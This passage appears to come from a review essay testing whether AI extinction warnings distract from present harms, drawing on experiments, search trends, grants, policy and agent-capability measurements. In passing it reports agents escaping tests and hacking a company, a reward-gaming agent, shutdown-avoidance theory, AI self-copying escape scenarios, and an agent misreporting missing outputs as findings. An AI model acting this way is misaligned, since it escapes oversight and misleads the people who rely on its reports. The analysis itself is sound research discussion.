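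The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, where readers of the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would have less impact. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they adjusted the P values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. The adjusted value for the drop was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Study 3 repeated the measure with more people and found a small rise that was indistinguishable from zero. That is a better reason to doubt the drop than the narrow miss, which would not justify dismissing the result on its own. Participants in Study 3 also rated every statement about immediate harm, whereas those in Study 2 rated one at random, so an odd reaction to a single statement would have had less influence there.

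These experiments test worry well, but they don't rule out other kinds of distraction. Like most polls, the ratings did not make anyone choose between risks. Reading five headlines once is also a poor substitute for months of news coverage. The experiments ran in 2024 and did not ask about agents. Hoes and Gilardi found that answers about existential and immediate risks formed separate clusters, as if people saw them as two subjects. An agent that breaks out of a test and hacks a real company fits both, and nobody knows whether the clusters would be as separate after the incidents of 2026.

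The findings fit a change of mind by a prominent critic, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*. He had made the distraction argument himself, but when the article came out he wrote that he had been wrong and had concluded this more than a year earlier. He separated the claim that individuals are distracted from the claim that political advocacy is, and thought events had supported neither. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, draws a similar distinction but is more cautious. It takes Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, and leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' time.

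### Policy, searches and grants in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely on an analysis from late 2023 that looked for signs that attention had shifted away from present harms after the first wave of extinction warnings. Its author worked in AI governance and disclosed being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics.

The main evidence on policy was the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed that October. It dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of hypothetical harms shifted resources and legislative attention, yet she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on privacy, workers' rights, elections and deepfakes, but these are weaker evidence because introducing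 a bill takes much less effort than passing one.

Google searches gave a mixed picture. Interest in most present harms and in the people who campaign on them was as high after the spring of 2023 as before, or higher. But interest in AI of every kind was growing, and present harms might have gained still more without the competition. The analysis therefore used a simple causal model, in which general interest in AI drives searches about extinction and searches about present harms, and extinction searches may then affect the rest. These were some of its estimates of what happens when interest in extinction rises by one standard deviation, a measure of a topic's usual variation:

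| Search topic | Estimated effect, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.5 |
| Emily Bender, a linguist critical of AI hype | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |

Copyright shows the clearest apparent crowding out, and AI ethics shows a smaller effect. But people also search for copyright because of songs, films and school projects, and searches for it rose overall by 1.3 standard deviations between the two periods. Most of the other estimates were indistinguishable from zero.

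The model's weakness is its assumption that only general interest in AI drives both kinds of search. A Senate hearing on both extinction and bias would raise searches for each, and the model would wrongly treat one increase as the cause of the other. Such errors could hide real crowding out, or create the appearance of it if news raised searches for one subject in a week when searches for the other happened to be low. The author conceded that the model was inaccurate and called the evidence weak.

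Critics of the extinction warnings were also gaining Twitter followers faster than before, and Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender had sudden jumps around the time of the warnings. So the debate did not silence them, but the public may not have learned more about biased hiring software, since reporters who needed someone to disagree with the warnings may have asked these critics mainly about extinction.

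Grants are harder to dismiss as evidence because they pay for work on present harms. The Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but did not say over what period. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so these figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a gradual decline.

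The last comparison is with the environment, where climate change might have distracted people from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Exposure to dirty air has fallen in richer countries over the past decade and barely changed in poorer ones. This suggests that attention to climate change did no great harm, although air quality might have improved faster without it. The comparison also makes the two kinds of concern look more compatible than they are for AI, because burning less coal helps with both environmental problems, while only some AI policies reduce both present harms and the risk of extinction.

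### Summits and research money

In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argues that governments could in theory deal with both superintelligence and more familiar problems, but that limited attention, resources and political capital often force them to choose. The headline experiments cannot test this claim, because it is about institutions. He cites the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI developers in 2023, which applied only to models more powerful than any then available and so left out the products the companies were already selling. He also cites the testimony to Congress of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who proposed licences for future systems and avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright.

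O'Shaughnessy also describes how present harms could be neglected even if officials had plenty of time. If officials treat superintelligence as a security threat, they will discuss AI in bodies such as the US National Security Council and the G7. Civil-society groups, which know most about AI's effects on civil rights, have no seat there, so present harms could lose their best advocates.

The British summit of November 2023 is the best example of both problems. Three of its four roundtables on risks were on subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Because the timetable was fixed, this took time from present harms. The organisers replied that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation, while the dangers they had chosen crossed borders. Their reply is reasonable if those other efforts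 were making progress, and Biden's order, signed the same week, suggests that one of them was. The order also went well beyond the narrow voluntary commitments of that summer, so in this case an early focus on future models did not prevent action on existing ones.

Britain's £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models crowded out work on present harms only if officials would otherwise have spent it on AI fraud or discrimination. If they would have spent it on other kinds of research, or on roads, then concern about extinction drew attention from matters outside AI, and the distraction argument fails for that money. The amount spent doesn't show which they would have chosen.

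*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (Karthikeyan and Boudourides, 2026) comes closer to measuring how institutions divide their support. It compares research on whether AI systems might deserve moral status or rights with research on reducing algorithmic bias. The two literatures were similar in size, with 9,694 publications on moral status and rights and 8,769 on bias. But the bias research had 3,808 distinct grants, compared with 1,384 for the other literature, and 902 linked policy documents, compared with 136. Relative to its number of publications, the bias research had about three times as many grants and seven times as many policy documents.

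Karthikeyan and Boudourides regard this as a misalignment, because speculative work appears in as many journals as work on documented harm. But a critic who feared that speculation was taking money and official attention could equally find the figures reassuring, because institutions mostly backed research on present harms. Karthikeyan and Boudourides say that their data do not show one literature displacing the other. The study is also only an indirect guide to the effect of extinction talk, since worry about how people might treat machines is very different from worry about extinction. It counted grants without weighting them by size, so a very large award would count the same as a small travel bursary.

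The legislative record is no clearer. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. His decisions count against the idea that extinction dominated his agenda, but they are little evidence of how much time legislators and lobbyists spent on the vetoed bill.

### The charge returns in September 2026

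The risk of extinction returned to the front pages in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower development. Within days, critics again argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, though they did not all mean the same thing by it.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks and was glad to learn what people inside the laboratories were thinking. But he argued that a constant focus on the end of the world had made things worse at a time when AI was already doing harm. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) argued that people who blindly believe the extinction warnings will miss the economic and social upheaval that AI could bring. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against this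 claim about what individuals notice, at least for short exposures, and so does the steadiness of everyday worries in Quinnipiac's polls.

Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, blamed the press for drawing attention from present harms. His argument is stronger because news space is limited, so a week of stories about human extinction must have displaced something. But much of what Bode found missing from those stories was corruption, deregulation and the failure of American regulators, which are problems far wider than AI. If the stories displaced coverage of those problems, they took attention from politics in general, and it is less clear that people harmed by AI lost out. Data from the OECD's news monitor are of little use here, because although incidents are a falling share of AI news, coverage of product launches and stock prices could have caused that as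 easily as coverage of extinction.

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found it suspicious that the executives issued their warnings just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She argued that, whatever the executives believed, talk of existential risk was a convenient way to avoid harms already known. Her examples can also support the opposite conclusion, because opposition to data centres grew during three years in which extinction was often in the news. The warnings evidently did not prevent that opposition, but they might have slowed it or might weaken it from now on. A fair test would compare how local campaigns fared before and after September, ideally in places where the warnings got different amounts of coverage.

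Gebru's version of the argument concerns law. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an interview from 1 October, she says that the heads of AI companies advertise their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". In her view, they are lobbying to regulate themselves so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Whether companies profit from fear is a separate question from whether fear distracts people. But if she is right about the lobbying, it could weaken protection against present harms even if voters and journalists kept those harms in mind, and neither polls nor headline experiments would detect the damage. Evidence for her claim would have to come from comparing drafts of bills and records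 of meetings with what regulators had planned before the warnings.

### Whether present harms crowd out advanced risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for more than two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, has made the reverse complaint, that smaller problems of the moment derailed efforts to prevent extinction. On this view, money and talented people go into correcting particular faults, such as biased answers, and the corrected products sell better, which funds more powerful models. Others who share his fear blame political association more than scarce attention. They say some American politicians came to connect the word "safety" with campaigns about bias, which those politicians disliked, and stopped listening to anyone who used it.

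Newsom's veto is some evidence for the reverse complaint, that talk of present harms draws attention from extinction. He argued partly that a law about the largest models would overlook smaller, specialised ones that could be at least as disruptive, so he was using one set of AI risks as an argument against a law on another. But he also feared burdening California's AI companies, and that might have been reason enough for the veto.

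Experiments could easily test the complaint. One of Hoes and Gilardi's groups read only about immediate harms, so they could compare its views on extinction with the control group's, but the regression results in their article are for the extinction headlines. The effect may not be the same in both directions, because a story about extinction makes AI look capable of almost anything, while a story about a biased hiring tool might make it look too error-prone to threaten humanity.

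How much the two causes compete also depends on the remedy. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and abuse from training data, which might help people whom a model would otherwise treat unfairly but do nothing to prevent extinction. A regulator who spends time on that has less time for extinction risk. Independent audits, clear rules on liability and stronger barriers around agents under test could serve both causes. Such barriers would have protected Hugging Face in July 2026, and people who fear a loss of control also want them.

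## What makes a risk speculative and how much attention it deserves

The third premise of the distraction argument is that present harms deserve more attention than superintelligence. Counting headlines or grants cannot test this. Critics who hold the premise usually say that present harms are real while superintelligence is speculative. But "speculative" can mean several things, and a good reply to one meaning may not address another.

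### Four meanings of "speculative"

A risk may be speculative because nobody has yet observed the harm, because it is far off, because its probability is unknown, or because it depends on a disputed theory. Critics often say all four of superintelligence, which makes them look like one property. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) sorts AI risks into "observable" ones, such as job losses and bias, and "speculative" ones, such as a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human interests. Its table gives the speculative risks a distant or unknown date, no observed impact and almost no chance that working on them now would help. Job losses count as observable, yet the paper's figure for them, more than 300 million jobs "at risk", is a forecast.

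A risk can be speculative in one sense but not in another. Nobody has seen an AI agent black out a country, but that might happen next year and would not require superintelligence. AI scams are well documented, but there is little data on their scale. A large asteroid strike is probably far off, but such strikes have happened before, astronomers can estimate how often, and nobody disputes the physics.

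In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers similarly mix four questions when they divide AI problems into near-term and long-term: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Today's systems could have effects that last for generations, for instance by changing what people expect to keep private, and a two-way division hides that possibility.

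It also causes misunderstandings. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He doubted that anyone could work productively on a problem so remote, so his objection was about the usefulness of effort as much as about timing.

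Some experts evidently think a danger can be remote and still matter. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work in or study AI, most of them academics. Of these, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They may have feared catastrophe from less advanced AI, or thought that somebody should work on a distant danger even if most people don't need to worry about it.

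### Catastrophe by accumulation

Whether anyone has observed a risk also depends on where the risk begins. Hinton once said that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024) disputes that division in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishing two routes to an existential catastrophe. The decisive route is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions weaken institutions over time until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

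Her illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated media have made reasoned public debate almost impossible, and poorly secured household devices let criminals attack power and communication networks. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, mutual distrust hampers the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The scenario contains no superintelligence, and no single system causes the outcome.

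Most of the ingredients of the accumulative route already exist in some form, but no one has yet observed them converging. If Kasirzadeh is right, people who work on deepfakes or spyware are also working on existential risk, whether or not they think of it that way. She proposes central controls like those on nuclear weapons for the decisive route, but for the accumulative route she proposes a network of bodies that each monitor a sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

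One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage could be permanent, which is what would make a collapse existential. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and another gradual one for omitting the social mechanisms that would carry people from one stage to the next, and considers such forecasts rather unlikely. Kasirzadeh gives no probability, but proposes computer simulations to test the idea.

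The two routes can also overlap. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), even a sudden collapse with a clear trigger follows a build-up of vulnerability. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that slow harm may lack any single event that reveals the whole process. Incident databases record events, so they could miss a dangerous accumulation even while listing many of its parts.

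### The case for a low bar

The philosopher Huw Price thinks critics of the extinction warnings have overlooked an elementary rule of safety. The more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it (Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*).

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded and killed seven people in January 1986 after cold weather damaged the seals in its booster rockets. Six months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned managers that a failure could kill the crew. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, they spent hours arguing for a delay. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. Managers and engineers also disagreed about the probability of a disaster. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure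 in no more than 1 launch in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later asked put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Price also points out that the two possible mistakes do very different amounts of harm. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart patients, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. If wrongly dismissing a risk could mean extinction, whoever wants to dismiss it should carry most of the burden of proof. As a rough standard, Price uses commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests that an acceptable risk of extinction would be no higher.

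One objection is that a rule like this would let anyone halt anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable in general but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts claim are far from tiny.

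Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a similar objection in their 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. If extinction is an infinite loss, then multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity, and no other problem could ever take priority. They also doubt that AI researchers believe the argument, because anyone who did would want to stop AI research at once. In October 2025, some people did call for something close to that, a ban on superintelligence. The objection about infinity is sound, but it does not apply to Price's rule, which uses large finite losses.

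Richards and colleagues are also closer to Price than their title suggests. They want some research on extinction to continue and deny only that the risk should rank with pandemics and nuclear war. Price's rule works best as a reason to investigate a risk before dismissing it. It is a much weaker guide to spending, because asteroids, engineered viruses and supervolcanoes meet the same low standard. Richards and colleagues cite asteroids as a threat that society sensibly gives low priority. Yet the response to asteroids shows roughly how a low standard for inquiry can be combined with a modest budget. Astronomers have tracked most of the largest asteroids that come near Earth, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one to test whether the impact would change the asteroid's course.

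### The dispute over power-seeking

Price relies on experts to separate serious warnings from imaginary ones, so the quality of the experts' theory matters. In the best-known version, companies will become able to build very capable agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Agents with the wrong goals will be much easier to build than agents with the right ones, and some of the faulty agents will seek power over people and gain enough to disempower humanity permanently. This argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power, money and continued operation help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would all pursue them.

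The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea is too weak for the purpose. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that its defenders tend to run together:

1. Power would help achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

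The conclusion requires the last claim, which does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

Defenders answer partly with examples of agents whose goals went wrong. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks such failures reveal little about more capable systems, which understand instructions far better. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the trials. It refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence because a model can describe good conduct in a conversation and still behave differently as an agent with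 tools. The agent incidents of 2026 are more relevant to how models behave as agents.

Other defenders offer a mathematical argument. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a simple model of an agent's choices, situations with more options are more useful under most possible sets of preferences. For example, suppose an agent faces four outcomes, one in which it is switched off and three in which it keeps running. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes without ties, and being switched off comes first in only six of them. In the other 18, the agent does better by staying on.

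Thorstad accepts the theorem but denies that it predicts behaviour. In his example, someone can help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Helping also comes first in only six of the 24 possible rankings of these options, but nobody concludes that a person has a one-in-four chance of preferring to help. Upbringing makes some values far more likely than others, and training does the same for AI agents. He adds that designers could replace the "off" state with a large set of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent could move among but never leave. By the same count of rankings, most agents would choose to enter those states. So either the danger has an easy fix or the count doesn't predict what agents will do. Even if an agent does avoid being switched off, it won't necessarily take over the world.

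*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which answers an earlier version of this criticism, agrees that nobody has yet produced a satisfactory general proof. But it points out that Thorstad mainly finds a lack of support for power-seeking, which is different from finding evidence against it.

Price considers that difference decisive, because a theory without a proof could still have a 5% chance of being true. Thorstad notes that the fear of extinction has produced an international summit, a Californian bill and more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, and he wants those who raise it to offer arguments strong enough to justify that much interest. Without them, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively better causes. The two positions are partly compatible, because a poorly supported theory can deserve investigation and still be a bad basis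 for expensive rules.

Even if the theory were completely refuted, other routes to catastrophe would remain. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish AI that pursues harmful goals of its own from AI that people misuse, for example to design a virus. Neither misuse nor Kasirzadeh's slow accumulation depends on agents that seek power.

### Planning for something vague and unseen

Some critics think superintelligence is an incoherent idea because intelligence is not one quantity. A chess champion, a good nurse and a pocket calculator each do things the others cannot, so it may make no sense to call a machine more intelligent than people in general. Richards and colleagues consider superintelligence hard to define, because human intelligence takes many forms and scores on a set of tasks may not capture them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which catalogues 143 lines of reasoning about AI and existential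 risk, includes the harsher argument that extinction scenarios amount to magical thinking, because they assume AI development is simple and predictable when real AI is too complex for such forecasts.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, the usual one, does not need a single scale of intelligence. It requires a system to greatly outperform people in virtually all domains, which one could check domain by domain. A machine could be a serious threat without meeting this definition, for example if it was far better than any person at hacking, persuasion and planning but bad at comforting patients. The objection about prediction is stronger, but it applies equally to confident forecasts that advanced AI will be safe. It counts most against detailed accounts of what goals a superintelligence would have.

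El Louadi's objection is more practical. He writes that sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better versions of itself, nobody has seen one, and that each uneventful year should make people more sceptical. He argues that officials cannot design or test controls for something that does not exist. They would also have to rely on advice from the largest AI companies, which could use their role as safety experts to escape rules on competition and privacy.

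Part of his evidence that AI progress is becoming steadily more expensive is weak. He notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose. But gains must shrink as scores approach 100%.

Sixty years without an intelligence explosion does not count heavily against the theory, because computers were far too weak for most of that time and both believers and sceptics would have expected nothing to happen. The point about designing controls is better, but it applies most strongly to rules for hypothetical machines. Officials can already require secure test environments for existing agents and check whether those environments work.

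Another version of the objection is that people have time to wait. Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on humans for energy, chips and raw materials, so it could not do without them until the whole economy was automated, and that people could reconsider at each step towards that point. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get resources by hacking, trading or manipulating people, and could copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. Their reply assumes that a superintelligence would have abilities that critics doubt.

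Their answer about earlier checkpoints is more persuasive. To stop before building a dangerous system, developers would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop together. But new abilities often surprise them, and competition rewards those who continue. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 open letter requested. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training twice after its agents misbehaved, which suggests that a visible incident can prompt one company to stop for a while, but a checkpoint without an incident would be much easier to miss.

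### Where the next unit of effort goes

Suppose an official accepts both risks as real and has one more resource to assign, such as a team of inspectors or a research grant. Using invented numbers, say present harms are certain to cause a loss of 100, while advanced AI has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100,000, which is an expected loss of 1,000.

| Use of the next unit | Expected loss | Share of it removed | Gain |
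|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Advanced AI, if effort is less effective | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Advanced AI, if effort is more effective | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |

The expected loss from advanced AI is ten times larger in every case, but where the unit should go also depends on how much of that loss it would remove. If it would remove 0.1%, the official should work on present harms. If it would remove 0.5%, the official should work on advanced AI. At 0.2%, the two options are equally good. So neither the greater severity of extinction nor the certainty of present harms is enough to show which should come first.

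The best use of money can change as work proceeds, because the first people to work on a risk usually find the easiest problems. A neglected risk may offer large gains at first and smaller ones later, so a sensible budget would probably divide its money between neglected and better-funded risks. Ng's remark comparing fears about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars amounts to a claim that spending would remove almost none of the risk. That is a much better reason to spend elsewhere than calling the risk "speculative".

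This reasoning assumes that the 1% figure is known. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who considers it effectively zero. If a unit of effort removes 0.1% of the expected loss, it gains 99 on Yampolskiy's estimate and nothing on LeCun's. The official can no longer rank the two uses without first judging whether the probability is above or below 2%, the break-even point.

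Combining the estimates does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how they are combined. If nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 50%, the average is about 5%, and the unit should go to advanced AI for a gain of about 5. The median, or middle estimate, is 0.1%, which gives a gain of 0.1 and sends the unit to present harms. No fact about AI determines whether to use the average or the median. Some experts also give estimates without being familiar with the arguments. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried were the least familiar with such ideas, perhaps because the arguments persuade people or because people who are already worried seek them out.

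People can also dispute the size of the loss. Someone who counts everyone who might live in future centuries could estimate it at far above 100,000, while someone who gives priority to the living or the worst-off could estimate it far lower. Prunkl and Whittlestone list such moral differences among the reasons researchers choose different problems, and better forecasts would not remove these differences.

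Disagreement about probability makes research into which estimate is right more valuable. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the 50% estimate is right and a nine-in-ten chance that 0.1% is right, and that the official has ten units of effort to spend, each as effective as the first. Spending them all on advanced AI gives an expected gain of about 51. If the official could learn which estimate was right before choosing, the expected gain would rise to 68. Learning this would therefore be worth about 17, or more than three units of effort spent on advanced AI. This is a stronger reason to set a low bar for inquiry than the size of the possible disaster alone. But no real study would settle the question so conclusively, and a study that could not change the official's choice would be worth nothing.

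## Whether agent products expand what AI can do

Any estimate of the danger from advanced AI depends partly on how fast AI is gaining abilities, and many people notice the gains through agent products. But people disagree about whether the products themselves expand what AI can do.

One view is that agent products do not expand what AI can do, because an agent is the same model run in a loop, and the model could have written every command it issues in a chat window. Another view is that an agent can do things the model alone cannot, such as finding out from a test that its repair failed.

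A patient person with a chatbot could imitate an agent by copying each command into a computer and pasting the result back. At one minute per exchange, 300 commands would take five hours. This example gives some support to both sides, since an agent product's scaffold would save the person those five hours of copying and pasting without changing the model's knowledge.

In this dispute, "capability" refers to four properties, each of which can change without the others. The last column shows how each applies to the 2024 repair of the requests library.

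| Property | Meaning | In the 2024 repair |
|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt ability | What the model can do in one reply, without tools | Write the missing check, if somebody showed it the right lines |
| Scaffolded ability | What it can do with tools, memory and feedback | Find line 428, edit the file and test the result |
| Reliability | How often it succeeds at tasks of the same kind | Unknown from a single success |
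| Reach | What its permissions and number of copies let it affect | One copy of the code, with a four-dollar budget |

The claim that agents add nothing is true only of a model's single-prompt ability, which a scaffold does not change. Even that ability may change over time, because developers now train models on tasks that involve tools, and demand for agents gives them a reason to do more of this training. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, including refining it for specific tasks.

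### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs its mistakes, any one of which ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
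| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets an agent complete tasks about ten times longer at the same rate of success, though someone who asks a chatbot one question at a time would barely notice the difference. A modest improvement in a model can therefore look like a new ability on long tasks.

Real agents can check their work and try again, which weakens the pessimistic case that the same arithmetic can support. LeCun made that case in 2023, arguing that small errors would accumulate until long answers from language models went wrong. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but finds and fixes nine out of ten of these mistakes, only 0.1% of steps contain a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Starting again also helps, since an agent with a 37% chance of success has about a 90% chance of succeeding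 at least once in five independent attempts.

Retrying is useful only if a person or program can recognise a successful attempt. Automated tests can check code and proof-checking software can check mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for a company logo. Mistakes must also be reversible. An agent that emails the wrong customer, for example, cannot take the message back.

Errors are also not always independent. Five attempts by the same model may all fail because of the same misunderstanding, and an early mistake can cause later ones. Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an early mistake of this kind at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit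 on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models, a conclusion that would have been wrong even if every later step had been flawless.

### Changing the scaffold or the model

Researchers can measure how much a scaffold adds by giving the same model several different ones. Yang and colleagues, who built the agent that repaired requests, did this with 300 real faults in Python software. In the simplest scaffold, a search program selected files that looked relevant and the model proposed a repair in one reply. The second gave the model an ordinary command line, and the third gave it SWE-agent, the team's own set of commands for searching, viewing and editing code.

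| Arrangement | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, with files selected by search | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| Ordinary command line | 11.0% | – |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% | 13.0% |

With SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo repaired nearly seven times as many faults as it did in a single reply. Slightly more than half of the gain came from access to an ordinary command line, which anyone could have provided. Claude 3 Opus repaired more faults than GPT-4 Turbo in a single reply, though only 13 against 8, but GPT-4 Turbo repaired more as an agent. A company that chose a model for its agent by testing single replies might therefore have picked the wrong one.

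Later comparisons held the scaffold fixed and changed the model. Some of the same researchers released mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of code that give a model little more than a command line. GPT-4o used it to fix about 22% of a set of 500 bugs that people had checked for fairness. Claude Opus 4.5, released a year after that version of GPT-4o, fixed about 74%.

In early 2026, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Neither commercial scaffold clearly outperformed the simple scaffolds that METR normally uses. For programming, having any scaffold makes a very large difference, but recent progress owes more to better models than to more elaborate scaffolds. This is a problem for companies that sell the scaffold as their main contribution, because a good model in a free, simple scaffold may be nearly as capable as a paid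 product.

Published comparisons often involve systems that differ in both model and scaffold. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. MindStudio, a company that sells software for building agents, pointed out that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. OpenAI's chart compared this result with those of older models tested without such an adapter. Using the adapter is fair if customers get the same setup, but some of the apparent gap between the models may be due to the adapter.

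The amount of computation can also affect how well the same model performs in the same product, though using more does not always improve results. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Aleinikov (2026) compared effort settings for the Anthropic model of that name on FrontierCode, a programming test. The model scored 49.1% at the second-highest setting, which cost $14.19 per task, and 45.7% at the highest, which cost about three times as much ($44.70).

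### Time horizons

METR uses a single measure, the time horizon, for both what a model can do with scaffolding and how reliably it does it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that an agent using the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

The blog emptysqua.re describes how METR calculated the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. People did the tasks first, with extra pay for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which a few very slow attempts affect less than they affect an ordinary average. Twelve models released between 2019 and 2025 then attempted the same tasks with no time limit. METR fitted a curve to how a model's success rate fell as tasks got longer, and found the length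 at which the curve crossed 50%.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though the agent itself may finish in ten minutes. Few employers would accept that failure rate. In METR's original study, the horizon for 80% success was only about a fifth as long. It would have been about a third as long if every minute of work carried the same risk of an unrepaired error, so assuming that errors compound at a constant rate gives only a rough estimate of how success falls as tasks get longer.

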